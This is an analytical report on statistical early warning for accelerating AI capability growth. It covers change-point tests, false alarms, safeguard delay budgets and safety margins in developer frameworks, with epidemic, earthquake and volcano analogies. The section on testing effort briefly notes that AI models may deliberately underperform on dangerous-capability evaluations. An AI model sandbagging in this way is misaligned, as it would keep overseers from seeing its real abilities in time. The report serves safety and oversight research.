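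Cao and colleagues advise against applying Page's rule to the pace between each model and the next, because subtracting successive observations doubles the variance. In their example, an engine sensor's upward drift is plain in the raw readings but almost invisible in the differences. In the AI example, a doubling of the pace adds only 2.5 points to each two-month gain, while the noise in each gain is 2.8 points. The formula for a jump in level then gives a delay of nearly eight releases, or about 15 months, compared with 4.5 months for the rule that uses distance from the old line. The 15-month figure is rough because neighbouring differences share a model and so are not independent. The rule that Anterola and colleagues propose also uses differences, but at five times the baseline a three-month gain is 15 points larger than normal, so the noise matters much less.

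A better simplification is to apply Page's rule for a jump in level to distances from the old line. In Cao and colleagues' simulations, this detected slope changes about as quickly as the specialised rule, but was much worse at estimating when the change began. Page's rule only needs a running total, so an outside auditor could run the alarm in a spreadsheet and use a slower analysis to estimate when the change began. The specialised rule can't be reduced to a running total. Liang and colleagues show that when the gap from the old line grows over time, a new observation can make an earlier date of change the most likely one, so the computer has to reconsider old dates at every step. For a few dozen AI models, this takes very little time.

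### A test on simulated histories

Ho and colleagues tested a cruder rule based on the slope ratio. They simulated histories with 40 to 120 new models a year, in which capability rises in a straight line until a chosen date and then rises faster. In a typical set-up, 600 models appear between 2020 and 2030, and the pace doubles in 2027. There are 30 benchmarks, which get harder at a steady rate. Each model takes a random quarter of them, and the simulation discards scores below 5% or above 95%.

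The detection method estimates each model's capability from the scores alone. It then fits a trend with one automatically chosen breakpoint, mainly to the record-setting models. If the ratio of the slope after the breakpoint to the slope before it exceeds a set value, the method reports an acceleration.

The method takes two to three months to detect a doubling when noise is moderate and all models speed up. The experiment also varied the noise, the size of the acceleration and the share of models that sped up. The heuristic gives a prediction for each.

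| Change in the simulation | Delay predicted by the heuristic | Delay reported by Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Eight times as much noise | 4 times as long | 4.1 times as long |
| All models speed up, not just a quarter | 37% shorter | 27% shorter |
| Pace rises fourfold, not twofold | About half as long | Slightly shorter |
| Pace rises eightfold, not twofold | About a quarter as long | Little different |

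The result for noise is very close to the prediction and the result for the share of models is reasonably close, but the results for larger accelerations are not. Ho and colleagues call this finding surprising and don't explain it. Any fitted bend may need a few models after the breakpoint, and the wait for those models would set a minimum delay. A method with frequent false alarms may also sometimes "detect" a twofold acceleration by luck, which would make the delay for small accelerations look shorter than it should. The settings are also uncertain, since the main text lists accelerations of two, four and eight times and the appendix lists 2.5 and five. Until someone repeats the experiment, it would be unwise to rely on the heuristic's prediction that a fivefold acceleration will be detectable in under two months.

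The delay of two to three months also assumes more models than any single company has. With 60 models a year, the scatter from the paper's example and a run length of 20, the heuristic gives a delay of 2.2 months, in line with the simulation. The delay varies inversely with the cube root of the number of models, so for a company with six record-setting models a year, two to three months becomes roughly four to six and a half. This conversion is approximate because the simulated fit also relied mainly on record-setting models, which are only a fraction of the 60.

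Ho and colleagues found an average false-alarm rate of 38%, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Many of these false alarms probably come from the slope ratio itself, which doesn't account for how many models lie behind each slope. In the example with 2 points of scatter, suppose the pace has stayed at 15 points a year and an analyst fits a line to only the latest models, spaced two months apart. The slope will be at least double the baseline 19% of the time with two models, 4% with three and 0.3% with four. A program that can choose the breakpoint tries many such short stretches. Requiring at least four models after the breakpoint would probably remove most of these false alarms, but at six models a year that means waiting up to eight months.

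Page's rule automatically gives little weight to a slope based on two models, however steep it is. Ho and colleagues describe their method as fairly ad hoc and expect that the literature on sequential testing, which includes Page's and Lorden's papers, could improve it.

On real scores, the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year at the 2024 breakpoint, a ratio of 1.95, just below the method's cut-off of 2. The method therefore missed the one acceleration that several other analyses confirm, despite a false-alarm rate of 38%. This is largely because of the cut-off, since the estimated ratio for a true doubling will fall below 2 about half the time. The exercise also does not show how quickly the method would have detected a change in 2024, because the data extended well into 2025.

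### How much to believe an alarm

A false-alarm rate of 38% means that the method gives an alarm in 38% of the periods without an acceleration. The share of alarms that are false also depends on how common accelerations are. Suppose that an analyst monitors 100 periods, 10 of which contain an acceleration, and that the method catches 9 of the 10. It also gives about 34 false alarms in the other 90 periods, so about 79% of its 43 alarms are false.

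| False-alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is real, if 10% of periods contain an acceleration | The same, if 50% do |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 16% | 63% |
| 38% | 21% | 70% |
| 14% | 42% | 87% |
| 5% | 67% | 95% |

The prior probability, 10% or 50%, is a judgement, and people who disagree about how close AI is to automating its own research will choose different values. At a false-alarm rate of 38%, an alarm multiplies the odds of a real acceleration by only 2.4 (0.90/0.38), which is too little to bring their estimates close together. At a rate of 5%, it multiplies the odds by 18. With the 10% prior and the 38% false-alarm rate, a second alarm from independent data would raise the probability of a real acceleration from 21% to 38%. But the ECI and the time horizon are measured on many of the same models, so when one is misleading, the other may well be too.

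The absence of an alarm is more informative. With the 10% prior and a false-alarm rate of 38%, if the method raises no alarm, the chance that it has missed an acceleration is less than 2%. That applies only to changes old enough for the method to have had a 90% chance of detecting them, which excludes a change that began last month.

Repeated checking adds false alarms of its own. An analyst who tests for acceleration after every new model, with a 5% chance of error each time, has a chance of

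1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

of at least one false alarm in twelve independent looks. At six models a year, that takes two years. Real looks overlap, because each one uses most of the same data as the last, and if every look has the same 5% error rate the true figure is lower than 46%. *Novel semi-metrics for multivariate change point analysis and anomaly detection* (2019) describes a way to keep the arithmetic exact, which is to set the line at each look so that the chance of a false alarm is 5% given that none has occurred so far. The average run length is then 1/0.05, or 20 looks. Even so, the chance of a false alarm in the first year alone is 26%.

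Trying several methods also raises the chance of a false alarm. An analyst who compares two indices, three starting dates and two ways of selecting models, then reports the most striking result, has tested for an alarm up to twelve times. Writing down the method in advance prevents this.

When looks are spread over time, each one needs a stricter test. To keep the total chance of a false alarm over twelve looks at 5%, the error rate per look has to fall to about 0.43%, which corresponds to a run length of 234 releases. This reduces the chance of a false alarm over two years from nearly one in two to one in twenty, but by the heuristic it raises the delay in the running example from 4.5 months to 5.5.

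## Working out the lead time and the safety margin

In the running example, a statistical alarm goes off four and a half months after the growth rate doubles. People then have to check the finding, decide on a response and build safeguards while capability keeps rising. The warning is early enough only if they finish before capability reaches the dangerous level. Company and evaluator documents from 2026 give actual durations for several of these steps, and the other durations are assumptions.

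### A delay budget

A faster pace can't appear in the data until a developer finishes models built at that pace. The four and a half months include this wait, but they apply only if the analyst sees each model as soon as it is finished, which outsiders usually don't. The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026. Model 2 was still unreleased when METR published its assessment on 5 November, so anyone relying on public models was at least three months behind. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that counting the unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7 times, in Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5, to METR's 1.9.

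The best guide to how much time to allow for testing is a limit in METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, an example policy for developers not yet at the frontier. The policy requires a developer to halt frontier development if it can't confirm within four weeks of starting its tests that its security matches the model's capabilities.

Outside review takes longer. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published a week later. METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on 8 May, more than two months after the report's date.

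Deciding was quick by comparison. On the day of METR's assessment, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish promised the company's own verdict on its threshold "in the coming weeks", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). By 10 November, the company's stock-market filing had changed from "may imminently meet" the threshold to "has met" it, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which relays information from a research-administration body. On 30 November, 25 days after METR's assessment, Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safeguards could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

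Building safeguards takes longest. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives dates for one project, an automated system that looks for flaws that let users get past the company's filters against chemical and biological weapons. The system had to match the combined findings of the hundreds of outsiders Anthropic pays to report such flaws. Anthropic set the goal on 19 February 2026 and met it on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic already had a technical approach in mind when it started. The project addresses a danger other than automated research, so it is only a rough guide to how long other safeguards would take.

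| Step | Months | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for new models and detecting the change | 4.5 | Calculated for the running example |
| Testing | 1 | Assumed, from the limit in METR's template |
| Outside review | 2.8 | METR's assessment, 12 August to 5 November |
| Deciding | 0.8 | METR's assessment to Anthropic's announced pause |
| Building safeguards | 7.5 | Anthropic's red-teaming project |
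| Total, one step after another | 16.6 | |

An outsider who sees only released models should add at least three months. A duration clause like OpenAI's may add nothing, because its three months (if that is what "several" means) pass while the analyst is still collecting data. If the rule starts counting only when the estimate crosses the threshold, the clause adds the full three months.

The hypothetical developer that started at 150 points and judged 175 dangerous has ten months before it reaches that level at the doubled pace of 30 points a year. On this schedule, its safeguards arrive more than six months too late. Running the review and the decision alongside the building work shortens the total to 13 months, which is still three months too long. To be ready in time, the developer has to begin building about two months before the statistical alarm goes off.

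The detection delay is harder to measure in the real case. METR compares Anthropic's pace since October 2025 with its pace before, and the company announced that it had crossed its threshold about 13 months after that date. Thirteen months probably overstates the delay, because the threshold depends on what caused the speed-up, and METR thinks that causes other than AI influenced the speed-up of late 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

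But some of the delay came from handling an estimate close to the threshold. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company expressed more doubt in the unpublished version. Its central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. More than two months passed before the company announced that it had met the threshold.

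### How far below the danger to set the alarm

A level trigger skips the slow statistical step, because testers only need to find that one model has reached the alarm level. Testing and building then take 8.5 months, or roughly nine, if the review and the decision run in parallel. Let D be this total delay and h the doubling time of capability. Capability grows by a factor of 2^(D/h) during the delay, so

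alarm level = dangerous level / 2^(D/h).

With D at nine months and h at seven months, the factor is 2.4. If the developer judges a time horizon of 100 hours dangerous, it should set the alarm at 41 hours.

The formula fails badly if the assumed doubling time is wrong. If h is really three months, capability grows eightfold in nine months. It passes the dangerous level after 3.9 months, about five months before the safeguards are ready. By the time they are ready, the horizon has reached 328 hours. The table shows the result for several true doubling times when the developer has assumed seven months.

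| True doubling time, months | Growth in nine months | Months until the dangerous level | Months without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.4× | 9 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.5× | 6.4 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 4.8× | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 8× | 3.9 | 5.1 |

The time until danger equals D times the true doubling time divided by the assumed doubling time. The two ends of the table correspond to METR's estimates of the doubling time, about seven months for the trend since 2019 and about three months for the trend since 2024.

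A cautious developer would use the shortest plausible doubling time, but the alarm may then go off much too soon. An alarm designed for a three-month doubling time is set at 12.5 hours. If the doubling time is really seven months, it goes off 21 months before the danger, a year earlier than necessary. That may be acceptable if the response is mild, such as starting to build safeguards, but halting development for an unnecessary year would be much harder to justify.

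On the Epoch Capabilities Index, where progress is roughly linear, the margin is a number of points:

margin = rate × D.

At the baseline of 15 points a year, a nine-month lead time requires a margin of 11 points. METR's estimate for Anthropic, 1.9 times the old pace, raises this to 21. METR also said it wouldn't be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3, which would put the margin anywhere from 15 to 34 points. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate was only 1.4 times, or 16 points, so a regulator that used this margin for the whole industry would set it too low for Anthropic if 1.9 is right. Bot Mutiny reports that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

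### A measured rate describes the past

Even an accurate growth rate can be out of date, because a new model's contribution to research shows up only in its successors' scores. In the invented example below, a company finishes a model every four months, and each model lets the company's researchers work 26% faster than the previous one did, so their pace doubles in a year.

| Months | Newest model helping with research | Pace, points a year | Points gained |
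|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | A | 15 | 5.0 |
| 4 to 8 | B | 18.9 | 6.3 |
| 8 to 12 | C | 23.8 | 7.9 |
| 12 to 16 | D | 30 | 10.0 |

At month 12 the company has just finished model D. An analyst with noiseless scores finds a gain of 19.2 points over the past year, 1.28 times the starting pace. But the researchers now have model D and are working at twice the starting pace. The 12-month average doesn't reach that pace until around month 20, eight months late.

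Anterola and colleagues think this lag gives companies a reason to accept their proposed rule, because a company can hardly complain that the rule triggers too soon. But the lag is a defect for anyone who needs lead time.

The margin formula also takes the pace as constant while the safeguards are under construction. If the pace r doubles every a years, the progress during a delay of D years is

r × a × (2^(D/a) − 1) / ln 2.

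If capability is growing by 30 points a year when the alarm sounds, and that pace doubles every year, capability will rise 29.5 points in the next nine months. The constant-pace formula gives a safety margin of only 22.5 points for that period, so capability would reach the dangerous level after a little over seven months.

Evidence that arrives sooner tends to be less reliable. In informal polls, Anthropic staff put their productivity with the newest internal model at about 12 times what it would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR gave these answers very little weight, Infobae reports, because people answered with little effort and one person's speedup is not the same as the company's. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had already recommended larger surveys with more finely graded answers, along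 with other leading indicators of AI progress. It also warned that research could speed up substantially before AI automates it completely.

The next model won't necessarily bring a further speed-up, since research may also get harder or run short of computing power or data. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about them several times during the assessment and has no confidence in that conclusion. The measured rate may also be too high. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, where progress may be unusually fast, and the baseline years may have been unusually slow. A developer could reasonably add to its safety margin to account for the newest model's contribution, but nobody has measured how much to add.

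### How testing effort affects the delay

Testers can also miss a dangerous ability that a model already has, which delays the warning. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) treats this delay most explicitly. It places all dangers on a single scale and assumes that each test looks for one level of danger and never detects a level above the model's true ability, so there are no false alarms. The testers' estimate is the highest level that any test detects, so it is a lower bound on the model's true ability.

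The quality of the tests enters through a sensitivity k, the rate of detection per unit of danger. If k is constant, the chance that testers still haven't noticed a threshold crossing when the model is x units past the threshold is

e^(−kx).

Doubling k therefore halves the typical rise in capability before anyone notices. In the paper's illustrations, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and danger rises by one unit per time step. The strong tests are four times as sensitive as the weak ones, and the published results match a k of 2 for the strong tests and 0.5 for the weak ones.

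| Tests | Average delay if testers detect the crossing | Chance of missing it altogether |
|---|---|---|
| Strong at every level | 0.5 steps | Almost none |
| Weak at every level | 1.5 steps | Just under 10% |
| Strong up to level 6, very weak above | Just under 0.5 steps | About 10% |
| Weak up to level 6, very weak above | 1.27 steps | About 40% |

The last row has a shorter average delay than the second, although its tests are worse. The average counts only detected crossings, and with almost no tests above level 6, testers usually detect a crossing early or not at all. A developer that reports only its average delay could therefore appear to detect crossings quickly while missing two in five. If the threshold lies above the level where tests become scarce, the chance of a miss exceeds 80% even for the strong programme.

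Bova and colleagues find that concentrating tests around the threshold leaves testers unable to see danger rising towards it. Testing only near current abilities leads them to underestimate the danger by a growing margin as models improve. The researchers recommend dividing a fixed testing budget between the two. They also expect competition to reduce that budget just as the more dangerous levels come into range, because companies racing to release have less time to build difficult tests.

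The model assumes a round of tests at every step of progress, so it leaves out the wait between rounds. Testing every T months adds T/2 months to the delay on average and T at worst. If a team can do only a fixed amount of testing each month, doubling the pace of progress spreads that testing over twice the range of danger and halves k. The delay in months stays the same, but capability gets twice as far past the threshold before the team notices.

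Bova and colleagues can't supply a number for the delay budget because they found no way to work out the sensitivities of real evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another testing organisation. They also concede that real tests produce false alarms and that AI models may deliberately underperform. Their exponential formula is still useful because it gives a developer a reason to keep testing well above the threshold, even after the current AI model has passed every check.

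### Margins in existing frameworks

Frameworks allow for delay mainly through testing intervals and early alarms, and METR's template contains both. It requires a full round of tests for any model trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last one tested, and a round at least every six months. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing power.

The first of these intervals adapts to the growth rate. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's baseline example, it takes 7.6 months to quadruple, so the six-month limit comes first. If progress is twice as fast, quadrupling takes 3.8 months, so tests become more frequent. This works only if the developer measures algorithmic progress. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, so a rule that counted only computing power would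 not have triggered more frequent tests.

The six-month limit depends on an unstated assumption about the growth rate. Over six months, the time horizon grows 1.8-fold if it doubles every seven months, but fourfold if it doubles every three.

The template's early-warning thresholds are test scores low enough that a developer is confident a model scoring below them lacks the dangerous ability. Google DeepMind's lower "tracked" levels serve a similar purpose. A footnote in the template mentions a safety margin, but the template doesn't give its size or a way to calculate it. The template's requirement for a safety case before each increase in scale is a better provision. In it, the developer must argue that the next round of training won't cross a threshold without safeguards in place. Because the argument concerns the next model, the developer can account for a faster pace of progress if someone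 has noticed it.

Anthropic's current policy schedules Risk Reports every three to six months, whatever the pace of progress. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, version 3.0 of the policy commits the company to pursue the relevant goals in its safety roadmap when a model crosses the threshold for automated research. But the company doesn't treat those goals as hard commitments, so the policy doesn't guarantee that safeguards will be ready by any particular date. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, does reduce one source of delay. It covers unreleased models and describes a review before the company starts using a model internally.

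A developer can check whether its schedule fits its margin:

longest safe testing interval = margin / rate − response time.

With a margin of 15 points and a response time of 8.5 months, a pace of 15 points a year allows 3.5 months between rounds of tests. At 20 points a year, the interval shrinks to two weeks. At 30 points a year, capability crosses the whole margin in six months, so the safeguards would be late even if the developer tested every day. To keep a six-month testing interval, the developer would need a margin of 18 points at the baseline pace and 36 at double the pace.

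## Acting on a signal that is still growing: epidemics, earthquakes and eruptions

In epidemics, earthquakes and volcanic eruptions, as with AI, waiting improves the estimate but leaves less time to act. Bank regulators can wait another quarter for better data because lending booms last for years, but cases in an epidemic may double every few days, and an earthquake warning system has only seconds. Volcanologists watch tremors that come faster and faster until, sometimes, the volcano erupts.

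### Epidemics: growth during the delay

An epidemic's growth rate, r, measures how fast the daily number of new cases rises. After t days, that number is e^(rt) times its starting value, and the doubling time is ln 2 / r. At a growth rate of 0.24 a day, daily new cases double every 2.9 days.

The better-known reproduction number, R₀, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune and no measures are in place. It shows how much transmission a government has to prevent, but not how soon. In the simplest model, everyone passes the virus on exactly g days after catching it, and R₀ = e^(rg), where r is the daily growth rate. An R₀ of 2.2 then means a doubling time of 7.4 days if g is 8.4 days, but 3.5 days if g is 3.9. *Challenges in control of COVID-19* (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2021) found that R₀ does not determine the growth rate in more realistic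 models either. A growth rate of 0.25 a day was consistent with any R₀ from 2 to 5, depending mainly on how much people infect others before they have symptoms.

A statement about AI can leave out time in the same way. In the previous section's example, each new model made researchers 26% faster than the last. The researchers' pace doubles in a year if a new model arrives every four months, and in six months if one arrives every two months.

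Pellis and colleagues estimated that confirmed cases in European countries doubled every three days on average in early 2020, before strong measures took effect, with a range of 2.2 to 4.3 days. The most cited early studies had put the doubling time at five to seven days. Under-reporting doesn't explain the difference, because a country that misses a constant share of cases still gets the correct growth rate, just as a constant benchmark error leaves a slope unchanged. The choice of dates affects the estimate much more, so the researchers fitted the same period for nearly every country, the nine days after the total passed 20 cases.

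From 13 March 2020, Britain told people with symptoms to stay at home and tested them only if they later needed hospital care. A new infection therefore took about ten days to enter the statistics, roughly five until symptoms and five more until hospital. This delay was about three times the doubling time of cases. For nine days after that first measure, British cases kept growing at the old rate and rose about eightfold. Italian cases followed much the same pattern after Italy closed its schools on 5 March.

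Suppose that cases double every three days, and that a region records 100 new cases on the day it imposes a lockdown that stops all further spread at once. Most people who will test positive over the next nine days already have the virus, so the daily count still climbs to about 800. An official who believes that cases double every five and a half days would expect only 310. If hospitals can cope with no more than 800 new cases a day, the region has to lock down when the count is 100, as the margin formula in the previous section also implies. If the lockdown doesn't work, the region finds out only after nine days, and a second measure takes nine more days to show an effect, by which time the daily count has reached 6,400.

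Britain's scientific advisers had assumed a doubling time of five to six days. By Pellis and colleagues' account, they and a team from Public Health England each presented an estimate of three days at a meeting on 20 March, and the advisers quickly revised their figure. Pubs and restaurants closed that day, though pressure for tighter rules was already growing. On 23 March the researchers presented the nine-day delay. With a three-day doubling time and a nine-day delay, hospital demand would probably exceed capacity even if the government acted at once, so the government could not wait to see whether closing the pubs had worked. The first national lockdown came into force the next day.

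### Why the newest counts are too low

Recent counts are also incomplete, because some reports arrive late. In the invented example below, the true number of new cases doubles every three days. Laboratories report 40% of cases on the same day, 70% within a day, 90% within two days and all within three.

| Day | True new cases | Share reported so far | Cases on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three days ago | 100 | 100% | 100 |
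| Two days ago | 126 | 90% | 113 |
| Yesterday | 159 | 70% | 111 |
| Today | 200 | 40% | 80 |

Because case reports arrive late, an epidemic can seem to have peaked while it is still growing as fast as ever. Epidemiologists correct for this by dividing each recent count by the share of cases usually reported by then, a method called nowcasting. The correction is least reliable for the newest day. Suppose there are 200 cases today and laboratories usually report 40% of cases on the same day. If they report only 35% today, the corrected figure is 175 instead of 200.

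Missing reports also distort estimates of the delay. In a growing epidemic most infections are recent, and the records so far include only those recently infected people who fell ill quickly, so the delay looks shorter than it is. Pellis and colleagues made their own estimates because none of the published estimates they had collected corrected for both the missing cases and the growth.

Faster measurement can reduce both cases and restrictions. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* simulates a government that adjusts its restrictions to the latest case counts. When rapid public testing cut the measurement delay from 14 days to two, total cases fell by 80% and the average level of restrictions fell by about 7%.

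### Austin's alarm: a level of hospital admissions

Austin, Texas, has used a COVID-19 alarm triggered by the number of new hospital admissions rather than their growth rate. Yang, Sürer and colleagues built it with the city's health officials in the spring of 2020, for an area of 2.2 million people, and describe it in *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (2021). It has four stages, from blue (masks and distancing recommended) through yellow and orange to red (an order to stay at home). The area moves up to yellow, orange or red when the seven-day average of new COVID-19 admissions passes 10, 20 or 120 a day respectively, and moves back down when the average falls below the same threshold. Each stage lasts at least two weeks.

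The designers chose hospital admissions because the other counts were slower or less reliable. Confirmed cases rose and fell with the amount of testing. Deaths came about three weeks after infection, so they would have been late to show a change in the epidemic's course. The number of patients in hospital depended partly on how long each stayed.

A trigger based on the level of admissions suits the city's aim, which was to keep intensive-care units from overflowing with as few days of lockdown as possible. The units have a fixed number of beds, so the danger depends on how many patients arrive. A steady 150 admissions a day could threaten them even without growth, whereas a rise from two a day to four would not. Growth is also hard to measure while numbers are small. If patients arrive independently of one another, the ratio of one week's admissions to the previous week's has a typical random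 error of 38% at two admissions a day, but only 5% at 120.

The growth rate still affects where the lines belong. Yang and colleagues simulated the epidemic 300 times under each candidate set of lines. They counted a day in each stage as ten times as burdensome as a day in the stage below, and kept the least burdensome set that left at least a 95% chance that the 331 intensive-care beds would be enough. They then compared this set with other rules over about a year of simulated epidemic.

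| Rule | Red stage begins when | Median days in red | Chance of running out of intensive-care beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin's four stages | Admissions pass 120 a day | 14 | 2.7% |
| Only two stages, yellow and red | Admissions pass 90 a day | 65 | 1.7% |
| Based on France's rule | COVID-19 patients fill 60% of intensive-care beds | 39 | 38% |
| Based on a Harvard institute's rule | Reported cases pass 25 a day per 100,000 people | 42 | 0% |

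The French rule does worse than Austin's on both counts, probably because it is triggered by intensive-care beds filling, which happens late in the course of the disease, so the red stage starts too late and has to last longer. The Harvard rule is safe but needs three times as many days in red as Austin's. The comparison favours Austin's rule because Yang and colleagues judged all the rules with the model they had used to design their own.

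In October 2020, Austin's hospitals cut their estimate of available intensive-care beds from 331 to 200, because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. The researchers found that the orange and red thresholds should be lowered. To protect public trust, the city didn't announce the change until admissions had begun to rise. It went to red on 23 December, and the number of intensive-care patients peaked at just under 200 on 12 January, so the alarm left almost no margin even after the update. By March, the county had 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people and Texas as a whole had 161, although other differences between Austin and the rest of the state may explain part of the gap.

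A level trigger doesn't need an exact forecast of growth. The pilot study for Austin, *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, found its thresholds fairly robust to uncertainty about future transmission, but not to weaker protection of vulnerable people. The thresholds also depend on how well each stage slows the virus. If people comply less than assumed, the units may overflow even when the city follows the rule exactly.

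### Earthquakes: the wait for a large one

An earthquake warning system detects a rupture near where it begins and sends an alert that travels faster than the seismic waves. Most systems estimate the earthquake's location and magnitude and calculate how strongly the ground will shake at each user's location. They measure shaking by its peak acceleration, as a percentage of gravity (%g). Shaking is light at 2%g and very strong at 20%g.

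Part of the delay comes from the earthquake itself, because a fault takes time to break and a large earthquake begins much like a small one. *Seismogeodetic P‐wave Amplitude* found that the first three to five seconds of data didn't distinguish the sizes of earthquakes above magnitude 7.5. During Japan's magnitude 9 earthquake of 2011, the warning system's magnitude estimate kept rising as the rupture grew.

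Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018), in *The limits of earthquake early warning*, calculated the longest warning that an ideal system could give if it lost no time on computing or sending messages. They assumed that a rupture speeds up and slows down about symmetrically, so the system can estimate the final magnitude halfway through. A rupture that is still speeding up after three seconds, for example, will last at least six. For a place 100 km away to shake at 2%g, the earthquake has to reach about magnitude 6.7, which the system can predict after four seconds. The strong waves travel at 3.5 km a second and arrive after 29 seconds, so the warning lasts about 25 seconds. For a place 65 km away to shake at 10%g, the earthquake has to reach magnitude 8. The system can predict that only after 18 seconds, about one second before the waves arrive.

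The most favourable case is a large earthquake that starts far from a city and ruptures towards it. Minson and colleagues simulated a magnitude 8 rupture that begins off the coast of northern California and runs south towards San Francisco.

| Shaking at which the user wants an alert | Earliest alert, seconds after the rupture begins | Warning time in San Francisco, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 2%g | About 20 | 48 |
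| 5%g | About 38 | 33 |
| 10%g | About 54 | 19 |
| 20%g | About 67 | 8 |

Eight seconds of warning is very little if the system needs two to send the alert and the user needs three to get under a desk. A user who is worried about shaking of 20%g can gain 40 seconds by asking for an alert at 2%g. That user will also get many unnecessary alerts, because most earthquakes that look like this one after 20 seconds will grow no further, and the city will barely feel them.

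Lowering the alert threshold doesn't give everyone much more warning. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* replays the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye with three different thresholds. Very close to the epicentre, alerts arrive at almost the same time whichever threshold the user chooses.

### How low to set the line

Even with complete information about a rupture, an earthquake warning system makes mistakes, because the shaking at any one place typically differs from the prediction by a factor of two. Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019), in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, measured the effect on ten million simulated earthquakes. A user who suffers damage when shaking passes 20%g, and who acts only when the system predicts at least 20%g, gets no alert for 72% of the damaging earthquakes.

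The reason is that small earthquakes are so common. Each step down in magnitude brings ten times as many earthquakes but only halves the shaking. There are therefore always many earthquakes with predicted shaking just below the alarm level, and some of them shake harder than predicted. An AI level trigger would have a similar problem if many models scored just below its alarm level and each score were uncertain.

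The best line depends on costs. Let r now be the cost of the damage divided by the cost of the action that prevents it. The formula in the paper for the share of losses that a user avoids is equivalent to

losses avoided = share of damaging earthquakes caught × (1 − 1 / (r × share of alerts that are correct)).

The table applies the formula to the paper's figures. A negative number means that the user would be better off without the system.

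| User acts if predicted shaking passes | Damaging earthquakes caught | Alerts that are false | Losses avoided, r = 100 | r = 5 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48.6%g | 2% | 6% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| 20%g | 28% | 31% | 28% | 20% | 8% |
| 8.2%g | 73% | 70% | 71% | 24% | −49% |
| 6.4%g | 84% | 79% | 80% | 4% | −116% |

A person who only has to crouch under a desk has a very high r and does best with the lowest of these lines, even though about four in five of its alerts are false. A printer who loses $200 by stopping the presses and $1,000 if they jam has an r of 5 and does best with the line at 8.2%g. The operator of a nuclear reactor, for whom an emergency shutdown costs more than $250 million, may benefit little from the system wherever the line is set.

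In general, the user should act whenever the chance of damage exceeds 1/r, where r is the cost of the damage divided by the cost of acting. Minson and colleagues expect that even users with little tolerance for false alerts will do best with an alert threshold well below the damage level. But their own formula puts the best threshold below the damage level only when r is greater than 2. At r = 2 the two are equal, and when r is less than 2 the best threshold is above the damage level.

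The formula also gives every false alert the same cost. If people begin to ignore alerts after several false ones, the low line saves less than the table shows. Minson and colleagues suggest that false alerts might instead serve as drills, but they acknowledge that no robust research exists on what the public wants or expects from these warnings.

The 1/r rule could apply to growth-rate triggers too. In the earlier example with a 38% false-alarm rate and a 10% prior, an alarm had a 21% chance of being real. If every real acceleration led to harm and a safeguard prevented all of it, the safeguard would be worth using at any cost below about a fifth of the harm. Earthquake engineers can estimate r because they know what a jammed press costs. Estimates of the harm from AI differ by much more than a factor of ten, so the rule is more useful for choosing which responses to try first than for setting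 the trigger threshold.

### Eruptions: extrapolating to a date

Before many eruptions, small earthquakes become more frequent and the ground moves faster. The failure forecast method, which the volcanologist Barry Voight proposed in 1988, extrapolates this acceleration to a date. If R is the rate of the signal, for example the number of small earthquakes a day, the method assumes that

dR/dt = K × R^α,

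where K and α are constants and α usually lies between 1 and 2. If α is 1, growth is exponential and the rate never becomes infinite. If α is 2, which fits most volcanic signals, the rate follows a hyperbola and becomes infinite at a definite time. The inverse of the rate, 1/R, then falls in a straight line to zero, and the analyst reads the predicted date off that line.

| Day | Earthquakes a day | 1 / rate |
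|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 12.5 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 16.7 | 0.06 |
| 30 | 25 | 0.04 |

In this invented example, the inverse rate falls by 0.02 every ten days and would reach zero on day 50. An inverse of zero means an infinite rate, which no real volcano reaches, so *Seismic background level (SBL) growth can reveal slowly developing long-term eruption precursors* treats day 50 as the latest date the rock could fail.

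The doubling time shrinks as the date approaches. On day 30 the rate takes ten days to double, on day 40 five, and on day 45 two and a half. Any fixed delay in measuring or deciding will eventually be longer than the doubling time. The forum participant who expected AI time horizons to follow a hyperbola was proposing this kind of curve.

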